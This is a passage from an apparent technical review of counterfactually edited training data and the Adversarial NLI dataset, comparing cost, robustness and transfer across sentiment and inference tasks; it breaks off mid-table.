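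Training on the edits weakens the shortcut, because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels. The hypothesis-only model scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that mixed originals and revisions.

### Reviews from other sources

All of these gains were measured on new examples made the same way. A model could also pick up the editors' habits, since BERT was right 77.3% of the time when trained to tell revised reviews from original ones. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that for sentiment, where many kinds of real reviews are available, testing on another real source is generally more informative than testing on rewritten reviews.

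Kaushik and colleagues also tested five models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, training each model once on the 3,414 original and revised film reviews and once on the same number of unedited ones. The models trained with revised reviews scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo, which scored 78.4% on Amazon reviews with the revisions and 79.1% without them.

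These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, balanced them and repeated the comparison with four models. The edits helped in all twelve cases, but some of the gains were much smaller. For naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier, the gain on Amazon shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3.

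Other researchers have since tried the same edits with stronger models. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on two sets of 8,173 examples each, one containing 2,203 human edits and the other none. The table gives accuracy without and with the edits, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Experiment | Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
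|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| First paper | BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |
| Balanced test sets | Naive Bayes | 74.3 → 78.6 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 82.3 → 86.3 |
| Balanced test sets | BERT | 80.0 → 83.3 | 72.6 → 82.8 | 84.3 → 86.6 |
| Retest | RoBERTa | 90.4 → 91.9 | 77.9 → 80.3 | 94.7 → 94.5 |

The same edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.0 points on the crowd workers' revised reviews and by 6.0 on the experts' contrast sets for IMDb. On ordinary text from other sources, the gain was at most 2.4 points, and there was none on Yelp.

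*CORE* (2022) reports a second retest, using the DeBERTa model and the full IMDb training set. Adding about 1,700 human edits raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.3% on Yelp and from 84.6% to 88.2% on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. On tweets the gain was only half a point. As a control, the researchers added the same number of unedited Amazon film reviews, and accuracy on SST-2 fell to 73.2%. I see no clear reason why a small batch of ordinary film reviews would lower accuracy that much, so I put little weight on the control.

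These experiments are fairly good evidence that training on edited reviews helps sentiment models on other sources, though only modestly if the model is strong. But they compare edited examples with equally many unedited ones, or with no extra examples, and never with the data the same money would have bought. IMDb already had thousands more labelled reviews for free, while each edited review cost over a dollar. The benefit also doesn't carry over to NLI, where *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of unedited data.

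### A toy model of why edits help

In the follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues tried to explain the gains with a small linear model. Let x₁ stand for the opinion words in a review, x₂ for incidental words such as genre, y for the label, and z for a hidden common cause of both kinds of words. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity,

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

where z and the u's are independent random quantities with variance 1. A regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. The incidental words are correlated with the label, but they add nothing once the model knows the opinion words.

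This changes if the model observes x₁ with a measurement error of variance s. The weights become

β₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and β₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

With s = 1, β₁ is 0.6 and β₂ is 0.2. As the error grows, β₁ falls towards 0 and β₂ rises towards 0.5, so the model relies more on genre. Kaushik and colleagues argue that something similar happens with text. The words are visible, but a network trained on limited data represents their meaning imperfectly.

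An editor sets x₁ by hand, once for each label, and leaves x₂ unchanged. The incidental words are then unrelated to the label, so β₂ is 0 however large the measurement error. The paper also considers the reverse case, where the writer's opinion causes the words. The incidental words then get some weight even without measurement error, and edits again remove it. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative and do not claim it fully explains the results.

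### Replacing words with noise

The toy model predicts that if the words that editors changed act like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier less accurate on other sources. Replacing the words that editors left alone should make the classifier rely more on the opinion words and improve its accuracy on other sources, at least relative to its accuracy on IMDb. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by corrupting the original training reviews to varying degrees. The table shows accuracy on Yelp and Amazon.

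| Random words replace | SVM, Yelp | SVM, Amazon | BERT, Yelp | BERT, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9 | 73.2 | 83.7 | 76.2 |
| All edited words | 51.5 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| 10% of unedited words | 80.9 | 74.9 | 85.4 | 78.6 |
| All unedited words | 81.4 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 61.8 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction well. When random words replaced everything the editors had left unchanged, it lost about ten points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp and 3.7 on Amazon. A Bi-LSTM also improved on Yelp and Amazon. BERT improved only at low levels of noise. It lost 13.6 points on Yelp when all the unedited words were replaced, compared with 31.4 when the edited words were corrupted. BERT may depend on intact sentences, unlike a classifier based on word frequencies.

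BERT's small gains at low noise are weak evidence for the causal account, because a little noise can evidently help BERT for other reasons. In another run, a program picked out the words that appeared to have the most influence on a model's output. Corrupting 10% of those words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 88.3%, a larger gain than came from corrupting words the editors had left alone.

The NLI experiment used words that people had marked as the reason for a label. In a sample with similar numbers of marked and unmarked words, BERT scored 74.1% on MultiNLI before any words were corrupted, 54.6% with all the marked words corrupted, and 61.9% with all the unmarked words corrupted. Corrupting the marked words lowered the score more, as predicted, but corrupting the unmarked words did not improve transfer.

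The follow-up also tested whether four automatic systems for reversing a text's sentiment could replace the human editors. Every model did better on every outside source when trained on the human edits. Those systems are now old, but newer ones are not reliably better for training. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that edits by language models reduced robustness on English NLI.

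### Features that editors leave alone

The causal argument depends on editors changing every feature that affects the label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) point out that a minimal edit usually changes only one such feature. If a premise has two children eating pizza, an editor can contradict the hypothesis "The two children are eating" by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as "horror" does in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. Using their own linear model, Joshi and He show that training on such incomplete edits can be worse than training without edits.

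They found the same problem in the NLI data from Kaushik and colleagues. After training on 700 seed pairs and 700 edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa got 79.3% of new insertions right but 67.8% of edits that substituted a word. When it was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs instead, it got 75.2% of the substitutions right. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

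The edits also strengthened an artifact already present in the seeds, the association between negation words in a hypothesis and the contradiction label. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, a model trained on the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs.

*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) suggests why sentiment suffers less from this. It used data in which people had only marked the decisive words, which is easier than rewriting a text. Training the ELECTRA model to find the marked words as well as the label raised its accuracy on Yelp from 79.0% to 84.6%, and marking a quarter of the reviews was enough for nearly all of that gain. On NLI the marks did not help, and ELECTRA's score on MultiNLI fell by more than four points. People had marked about 21% of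 the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, but about 80% in the NLI pairs. Words like "amazing" express approval in almost any review, so a model can learn them from a limited number of edits. In NLI nearly any word can decide the label, depending on the other sentence, so a few thousand edits cover only a small part of the possible cases.

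## Edited examples against new ones at the same cost

Most of the experiments with edited film reviews compared equal numbers of edited and unedited examples. But someone buying training data has a fixed budget, so the number of examples they can buy depends on the price. If edits are much cheaper than new examples, they may be the better purchase even when each one improves a model slightly less, but edits that cost as much or more have to improve it more than new examples would.

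### A budget for yes-or-no questions

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They paid crowd workers to change a question so that its answer flipped, adding or removing at most four words. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da Vinci's Demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of da Vinci's Demons?" (yes). Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that these workers disagreed about or could not answer from the passage. This left 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each made up of a seed question and its edits.

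The workers also saw how a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ responded, and kept editing each seed until the model had low confidence in the correct answer, even if it still answered correctly. The edits are therefore harder than a random selection would be, which may account for some of their value as training data.

The budget model sets the price of a new question at 1. The cost ratio r is the price of an edit relative to a new question, c is the number of questions in a cluster, and C is the number of clusters. The total budget b is then

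b = (1 + (c − 1) × r) × C

If an edit costs 0.6 times as much as a new question (r = 0.6), a cluster of one new question and three edits costs as much as 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 new questions. A budget that buys 1,500 new questions would therefore buy 535 clusters, or 2,140 questions in total. The table shows this calculation for three cost ratios.

| Cost ratio | Price of a cluster of four | Clusters | Questions in clusters | New questions for the same money |
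|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on samples of both kinds. They tested it on the original BoolQ test set, the 339 expert edits of BoolQ from Gardner and colleagues, and 260 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset. They report that, at a cost ratio of 0.6, training on the clusters raised accuracy by 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, with little or no loss on BoolQ. A figure caption in the same paper gives lower gains at that ratio, of 3% to 5%. At a ratio of one third, the gains were about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC.

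The advantage disappeared when edits cost as much as new questions. With a budget of 3,700 and a cost ratio of 1, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. So an edit was worth about as much as a new question, and the gains at lower ratios came from buying more questions with the same budget. Those gains are also uncertain, because a single accuracy score on 260 questions has a standard error of nearly three points.

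The paper's appendix gives results for the full datasets. These results approximate a comparison at a ratio of 1, because the edited training set has 9,727 questions and the original has 9,427.

| Training data | MultiRC | Experts' edits | Original BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 70.3 | 71.1 | 86.1 |
| Edited set | 76.5 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| Both | 78.8 | 76.4 | 85.5 |

Training on the edited set gave better scores on questions from another source, slightly worse scores on the experts' edits, and much worse scores on ordinary BoolQ questions. Training on both sets avoided nearly all of the loss on BoolQ and gave the best scores elsewhere, but used twice as much data.

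The favourable cost ratio of one third is partly a guess. An edit cost $0.20, but Khashabi and colleagues assumed $0.60 for a new question because they did not know what BoolQ had cost. Its questions came from Google searches, so nobody had paid for the writing.

### The same number of SNLI pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, made the comparison for NLI. They used the edited SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had bought from crowd workers, and trained RoBERTa on three sets:

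- 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 seeds and their edits;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, which they drew at random five times;
- the 1,700 seeds alone.

The out-of-distribution test was MultiNLI. Models trained on the edited set did better on it than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The improvement over the seeds may come from having more varied text. The seeds contain 21,500 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the ordinary set 60,200. An edit repeats most of its seed, so it adds less new language than a new pair.

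Huang and colleagues also tested their models on two collections of challenge examples. One, which a program generated from MultiNLI, covers six difficulties such as antonyms, numbers and misspellings. The other tests knowledge of word meanings, sentence structure, logic and the world. Models trained on the edited and ordinary sets performed similarly in most categories.

The clearest exception was the negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This leaves the correct label unchanged but may mislead a model that links negation with contradiction. The model trained on edits did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 seeds alone, so adding 6,600 edits had made the model less robust to negation. Joshi and He later found the same effect, with accuracies of 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training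 on ordinary pairs.

Joshi and He also found that the edits strengthened a second shortcut. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and this pattern held in a larger share of the edited pairs than of the seeds. The effect on accuracy is hard to measure because models trained on either kind of data scored under 10% on examples designed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

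### Does editing save time?

Huang and colleagues concluded that paying crowd workers for edits as training data had no obvious value. Their conclusion assumes that an edit takes about as long as a new example, for which they cite *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020). For that study, professional annotators produced NLI pairs in several ways. In the standard method, they saw a premise and three empty boxes, one for each label. In two others, the boxes already contained a sentence to edit, either the premise itself or a similar sentence from Wikipedia.

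The researchers expected the ready-made text to save time, but each method took 3 to 4 minutes per premise, or about 1 to 1.3 minutes per pair. This implies that edited and new examples cost about the same. However, annotators could delete the supplied text, so the task was looser than the minimal edits that Kaushik and colleagues requested.

Minimal edits may well take longer than writing new examples. Workers in the pilot runs by Kaushik and colleagues spent about 4 minutes on each revised NLI sentence. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paid $0.30 to $0.40 for each new hypothesis and aimed for a wage of $15 an hour, which implies 1.2 to 1.6 minutes. At the same wage, an edit would then cost 2.5 to 3.3 times as much as a new hypothesis, or 1.25 to 1.7 times as much if the 4 minutes covered both of a worker's edits in one job. These figures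 are rough because the workers and instructions differed, but they don't support the idea that NLI edits are cheap.

If an edit costs 2.5 times as much as a new pair, one seed and four edits cost as much as 11 new pairs (1 + 4 × 2.5). The edited training set has 1,666 of these clusters, so the same money would have bought about 18,300 new pairs. Huang and colleagues compared the edited set with only 8,300 new pairs, and training on the edited set still did not give better results.

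Bowman and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because their methods took similar amounts of time and each produced 8,500 training pairs. The table shows results for new hypotheses and for the two kinds of edit. Lower hypothesis-only accuracy, in the first column, means fewer artifacts. The last two columns show average scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight other language tasks, for two models trained first on the NLI pairs and then on each task.

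| NLI training data | Hypothesis only | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| New hypotheses | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Edits of the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edits of a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |

Editing removed many of the artifacts but did not improve transfer. On MultiNLI, one kind of edit did slightly better than new hypotheses and the other slightly worse. On the SuperGLUE tasks, both did worse. More than half of RoBERTa's loss there comes from one small task based on Winograd's sentences, and XLNet lost less than a point, so I would not conclude that editing does much harm, but there is no sign that it helps. Bowman and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing encourages creativity that is useful for training, and that some artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

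Cheaper examples can also produce a less accurate model for the same money. Vania and colleagues spent $1,791 on some 3,000 newly written pairs and the same amount on more than twice as many pairs that a program assembled from news sentences and people only labelled. RoBERTa averaged 56.6% accuracy over nine NLI test sets when trained on the written pairs and 52.8% when trained on the assembled ones. In a second comparison, using Wikipedia, the two averages were almost equal.

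### How edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He's linear model shows how a correct edit can make a model worse. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the model sees three features of each example:

x₁ = 0.6y + u₁, x₂ = 0.8y + u₂, x₃ = y + u₃

The u's are independent noise with variance 1, and I chose the coefficients for illustration. The features x₁ and x₂ are valid, like the verb and the number in "The two children are eating". The feature x₃ is an artifact that happens to correlate with the label in this dataset.

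On ordinary data, all three features help predict the label, so a linear regression uses them all. An ideal model would ignore the artifact, x₃. If editors flip the label by changing only x₁, then x₂ and x₃ lose all correlation with the label, as "horror" did in the edited film reviews. The regression therefore gives both a weight of zero, even though x₂ is valid.

| Training data | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ | Error |
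|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With edits of x₁ and x₂ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits of x₁ only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output on new data in which the artifact is unrelated to the label. Editing both valid features gives the ideal model. Editing only one removes the artifact completely but gives a larger error than not editing at all.

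More generally, let a be the edited features' share of the valid signal, measured by squared coefficients. In the example a is 0.6² = 0.36, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The errors are

originals only: 1/6

with incomplete edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Edits therefore reduce the error only if a is greater than one half. Joshi and He's paper gives a threshold of about 0.77, but its proof mistakenly treats the edited and unedited valid features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Correcting this loosens the conditions under which edits help, but the argument still holds. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a similar model by comparing the direction of its weights with that of the ideal weights. With the strengths used here, their formulas also give a break-even point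 of one half.

The linear model assumes unlimited data and an editor who never changes some of the valid features. Real editors vary what they change, but they may not vary it enough to cover those features.

### More kinds of edit, and more edits

Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six types. Phrase replacements, word replacements and insertions made up 84% of the classified examples. Quantity changes made up 5% and negation changes 3%, although either can easily determine whether one sentence contradicts another.

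To test variety, they started with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each added type, and RoBERTa trained on all six types did better than RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs, so a small, varied set of edits can be worth paying for.

Edits gave better results on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 training examples. Above that, the accuracy of the model trained on edits levelled off, and the model trained on ordinary pairs overtook it. Joshi and He argue that this happens because new pairs keep introducing new valid features, while additional edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change.

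The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. A stronger model may already be able to learn from the rarer features in ordinary pairs, so it would gain less from the edits.

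The problem seems to be smaller when edits make up a small part of the training data. In another experiment, Joshi and He trained on 7,000 SNLI pairs, replacing 10% of them with edits of a single type. On a test containing all types of edit, accuracy was 71.4% without the replacement and between 72.9% and 73.4% with it. On BoolQ, they replaced 683 of 9,427 questions with edits that only substituted words. Accuracy rose on all five types of edit they tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. When they used negation edits instead, accuracy on substituted words and phrases fell by over two points. All these tests consisted of seeds and edits made the same way, so they do not show whether a small share of edits also helps on data from elsewhere.

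### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Adding edits to a small seed set usually helps, because it gives the model more data. Replacing new examples with the same number of edits is a harder test, and the SNLI edits mostly failed it. In Khashabi and colleagues' budget experiment, the edits did well because the researchers assumed a price at which they could buy more edits than new examples.

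The benefit of editing also depends on the task. Models trained on edited film reviews generally did better on other sources than models trained on the same number of unedited ones, probably because editors change most of the features that decide sentiment but not most of those that decide NLI labels, as Fan and colleagues also argue. Training set size alone cannot explain the difference, because the film-review comparison used about 3,400 examples, well above the 2,000 at which the SNLI edits lost their advantage. Stronger pretraining reduced the benefit in both tasks.

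The BoolQ results remain hard to reconcile. Joshi and He found that training on edits worked about as well on MultiRC as training on ordinary questions at around 1,000 examples, but fell behind as the training set grew. But Khashabi and colleagues' full edited set, with nearly 10,000 questions, was 6.2 points better. Joshi and He report F1 instead of accuracy, which may account for part of the difference, and Khashabi and colleagues' test set is small. I think there is only weak evidence that BoolQ edits transfer to other sources better than new questions do.

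Given the measured times, new examples look like the safer choice for a buyer who needs several thousand NLI pairs. Edits make more sense when suitable new examples are scarce. Khashabi and colleagues point to low-resource languages and products with little real user data, where editing the available examples may be the only way to get more data.

### Attempts to repair the method

Later researchers tried to get more from existing edits by changing how models train on them. Fan and colleagues call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and add two penalties to the usual training objective:

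L = L_P + α × L_IRM + β × L_OCD

L_P is the ordinary prediction loss, and α and β weight the penalties. The first penalty, L_IRM, treats the originals and the edits as two environments. It is positive if slightly rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in either one, which encourages the model to use features that work equally well in both. The originals still contain the valid features that editors left alone, so this should help the model keep using them.

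The second penalty, L_OCD, compares the model's internal representations of an original and its edit. The method splits each representation, a list of numbers, into a part that affects the predicted label and a part that does not. The penalty is the squared distance between the parts that do not affect the label, which pushes the model to represent the original and its edit differently only in ways that affect the label.

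The table shows average accuracy on data from other sources after training on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. The other sources are SST-2, Amazon and Yelp for sentiment, and the two parts of MultiNLI for NLI.

| Model | Sentiment, usual training | Sentiment, with penalties | NLI, usual training | NLI, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.6 | 74.3 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| BERT | 88.4 | 90.1 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
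| RoBERTa | 91.6 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The penalties helped in every case, usually by one or two points. Fan and colleagues also found that edits generally did better than an equal amount of unedited data even without the penalties, except for the BiLSTM on NLI. Their finding conflicts with the SNLI results from Huang and colleagues. A shorter version of the work, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), says more cautiously that edits do not always beat the same amount of unedited data.

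Other repairs use contrastive learning, which trains a model to give some texts similar internal representations and others different ones. *PairCFR* (2024) applies it to pairs of original and edited examples. *SALAD* (2025) has a language model write the edits, and for NLI it uses only changes between entailment and contradiction, leaving out the neutral label.

Recent work mostly compares edits with no extra data, so it does not show how new examples would have performed at the same cost. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that adding edits by language models improves accuracy on both original and human-edited test sets. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, the best automatic edits raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs but only from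 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test. Simpler edits from a word list lowered the ordinary score to 86.8%. *Macro* (2026) also found that the quality of the edits matters, as its own edits improved accuracy on two classification datasets while those from a competing method reduced it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The task seems to matter too. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the same kind of automatic edits made models less robust on English NLI but generally more robust on SIB200, a topic classification dataset.

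## Adversarial NLI: writers against a live model

Unlike the edited datasets, Adversarial NLI (ANLI) consists of new hypotheses that people wrote to fool a live model. Nie and colleagues collected it in three rounds, training a new model after each one. They wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer than SNLI and MultiNLI had, and training data that would fix the weaknesses the writers found.

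### One round, step by step

The premises were passages of several sentences. For each passage and target label, a writer had up to five tries in the first round, and ten in later rounds, to write a hypothesis that fooled the model. Once the model chose the wrong label, the writer explained why it might have gone wrong, and other workers checked the passage and hypothesis.

One passage said that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are made for hand-to-hand combat. The target label was contradiction, and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled the pair an entailment. The first checker agreed with the writer, the second chose neutral, and a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

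The outcome determined where an example could go:

| Outcome | Use |
|---|---|
| The model was right | Training only, without a check |
| The model was wrong and two checkers agreed with the writer | Training, development or test |
| The model was wrong and two checkers agreed on another label | Training only |
| The model was wrong and the checkers reached no agreement | None |

The test sets therefore contain only verified model errors. They have equal numbers of each label, and some examples come from writers whose work is not in the training data.

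In the first round, the writers faced BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second, they faced a group of RoBERTa models whose training data also included data from the first round and FEVER, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The system picked one of these models at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third-round models were also trained on data from the second round. All passages came from Wikipedia until the third round, which added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

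### The effort behind a verified error

Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder, but they report only effort, not wages. The percentages in the table are shares of all submitted examples.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 162,865 |
| Apparent errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 18.54% |
| Verified errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 9.52% |
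| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Mean seconds per verified error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 283 |
| Median seconds per verified error | 125 | 189 | 157 | 156 |

The second model was much harder to fool than the first, but it was a RoBERTa rather than a BERT, so the improvement can't be due to the new training data alone. Writers needed less time in round 3, apparently because the new genres made the task easier. On that round's Wikipedia passages alone, they still took 337 seconds on average, and only 6.92% of submissions became verified errors. The median time is far below the mean because a minority of difficult cases took up much of the time.

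Checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. Without their checks, roughly half the test's pairs would have had wrong or disputed labels.

The reported times probably understate how long it takes to produce a verified error. If 9.52% of submissions are verified errors, each verified error takes about 10.5 submissions, yet the reported mean is 5.7 tries. The mean apparently leaves out passages on which the writer gave up or the check failed. At about 50 seconds a try, 10.5 submissions take nearly nine minutes. At the $15 an hour that Vania and colleagues aimed to pay, that is about $2.20 of writing time, before bonuses and the cost of checking.

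Most of the other submissions become training examples, at about 20 cents each. The rates imply about 16,100 verified errors in the whole dataset, of which 6,400 went into the development and test sets. That leaves about 9,700 for training, or 6% of the training examples. The rest of the training set is mostly attempts that did not fool the model.

Unverified examples appear to be less useful for training than verified errors. When Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, verified errors led to much higher accuracy, while unverified examples left it at chance in the later rounds. However, ANLI's tests also consist of verified errors, which favours training data selected in the same way.

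### From one round to the next

Writers tried to fool BERT only in round 1, so its scores on rounds 2 and 3 are the fairest measure of transfer. The table shows BERT's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. Guessing would score 33.3% on each ANLI round.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
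| The same, with round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| The same, with rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| The same, with all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

Training on round 1 data raised BERT's accuracy from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3, neither of which is better than guessing. Adding round 2 data raised accuracy by another 12.6 points on round 2 but only 4.1 on round 3, where BERT just reached chance. The data therefore helped with new examples made the same way, but hardly at all with examples written to fool the next model.

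Transfer in the other direction was better, with round 2 data raising accuracy on round 1 by 13 points. Round 2 also had nearly three times as many examples as round 1, so the amount of data may have mattered as much as the kind. The extra data did not improve accuracy on MultiNLI, which stayed near 86%.

Adding round 1 data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on round 2 from 24.2% to 19.3%, and adding round 2 data lowered its accuracy on round 3 from 22.0% to 20.4%. The round 2 test consists of pairs that had fooled RoBERTa models with the same training, so another model trained that way is bound to do badly on it. It scores above zero only because each pair had to fool just one model in the group. The drops therefore aren't evidence that the added data made RoBERTa worse.

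A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose models A and B each judge 80 of 100 submissions correctly, and 12 submissions fool both. If the writers were trying to fool A, the test consists of A's 20 errors. A scores 0% and B scores 40% (8 of 20), although they are equally accurate on all 100 submissions. B's score depends on how many errors it shares with A. BERT scored below chance on round 2 before it was trained on any ANLI data, so it evidently shared many weaknesses with RoBERTa.

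The same selection distorts model rankings. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on round 3 and XLNet, which the writers never worked against, scored 48.3%, although RoBERTa was better on MultiNLI.

### The writers' habits

ANLI's hypotheses don't share the artifacts of SNLI and MultiNLI, but they have some of their own. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on the two older datasets scored between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, which is no better than guessing. With ANLI and FEVER added to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. The full model, which also received the premise, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%.

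So the premise added less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that these tests were so hard that the best models of the time could do no better than guess from the hypothesis alone. That is plausible, but the small difference also means that much of RoBERTa's gain on these rounds may have come from patterns in the writers' phrasing.

Results on examples from writers absent from the training data support this suspicion. Models without ANLI training did about as well on these examples as on the whole test. Models with ANLI training did 3 to 5 points worse. RoBERTa, for example, scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on the unfamiliar writers. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but for BERT and RoBERTa they are roughly a fifth of the gain from training on ANLI.

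### Ordinary NLI data

To separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, then replaced part of that data with ANLI while keeping the total constant. Accuracy rose by 25 points on ANLI's round 1, 18 on round 2 and 9 on round 3. It rose from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI and stayed at 90.8% on MultiNLI. A second comparison, with less data, changed accuracy on the ordinary tests by half a point or less, in both directions. The results on ANLI's own tests support their description of the adversarial data as more efficient, but the results on ordinary data show only that the replacement did no harm.

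RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. The match is partly due to RoBERTa being the stronger model, since it scored 90.8% when trained on those same pairs.

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner comparison by training the same model, T5, separately on each dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters. WANLI is an NLI dataset that people and a language model produced together. The last column gives accuracy on 490 machine-written pairs with human labels.

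| Training data | MultiNLI | ANLI | WANLI | Machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (392,000 pairs) | 92.1 | 55.4 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| ANLI (162,000 pairs) | 90.0 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 82.9 |

Training on ANLI and training on MultiNLI gave nearly equal results on the two tests that belong to neither dataset. ANLI has fewer than half as many pairs, and the tests may favour MultiNLI because the makers of both tests drew on it. Small models benefited much less from ANLI. The smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, scored 70.4% on MultiNLI after training on ANLI, compared with 83.4% after training on MultiNLI.

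ANLI training also brought no obvious gain in consistency. In the word-replacement test by Zgreabăn and colleagues, some models had been trained on a mixture that included ANLI, but the two models that best maintained their accuracy across variants were a BERT trained only on SNLI and a Llama model given examples in its prompt.

### Stress tests, and what the writers tried

Tests on other adversarial sets gave mixed results. Nie and colleagues compared two RoBERTa models, one trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER and the other on the same data plus ANLI. They tested both on six program-generated stress tests and on the Hard subset of SNLI, which contains the examples a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Before each test, they tuned the models on that test set's development data.

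| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
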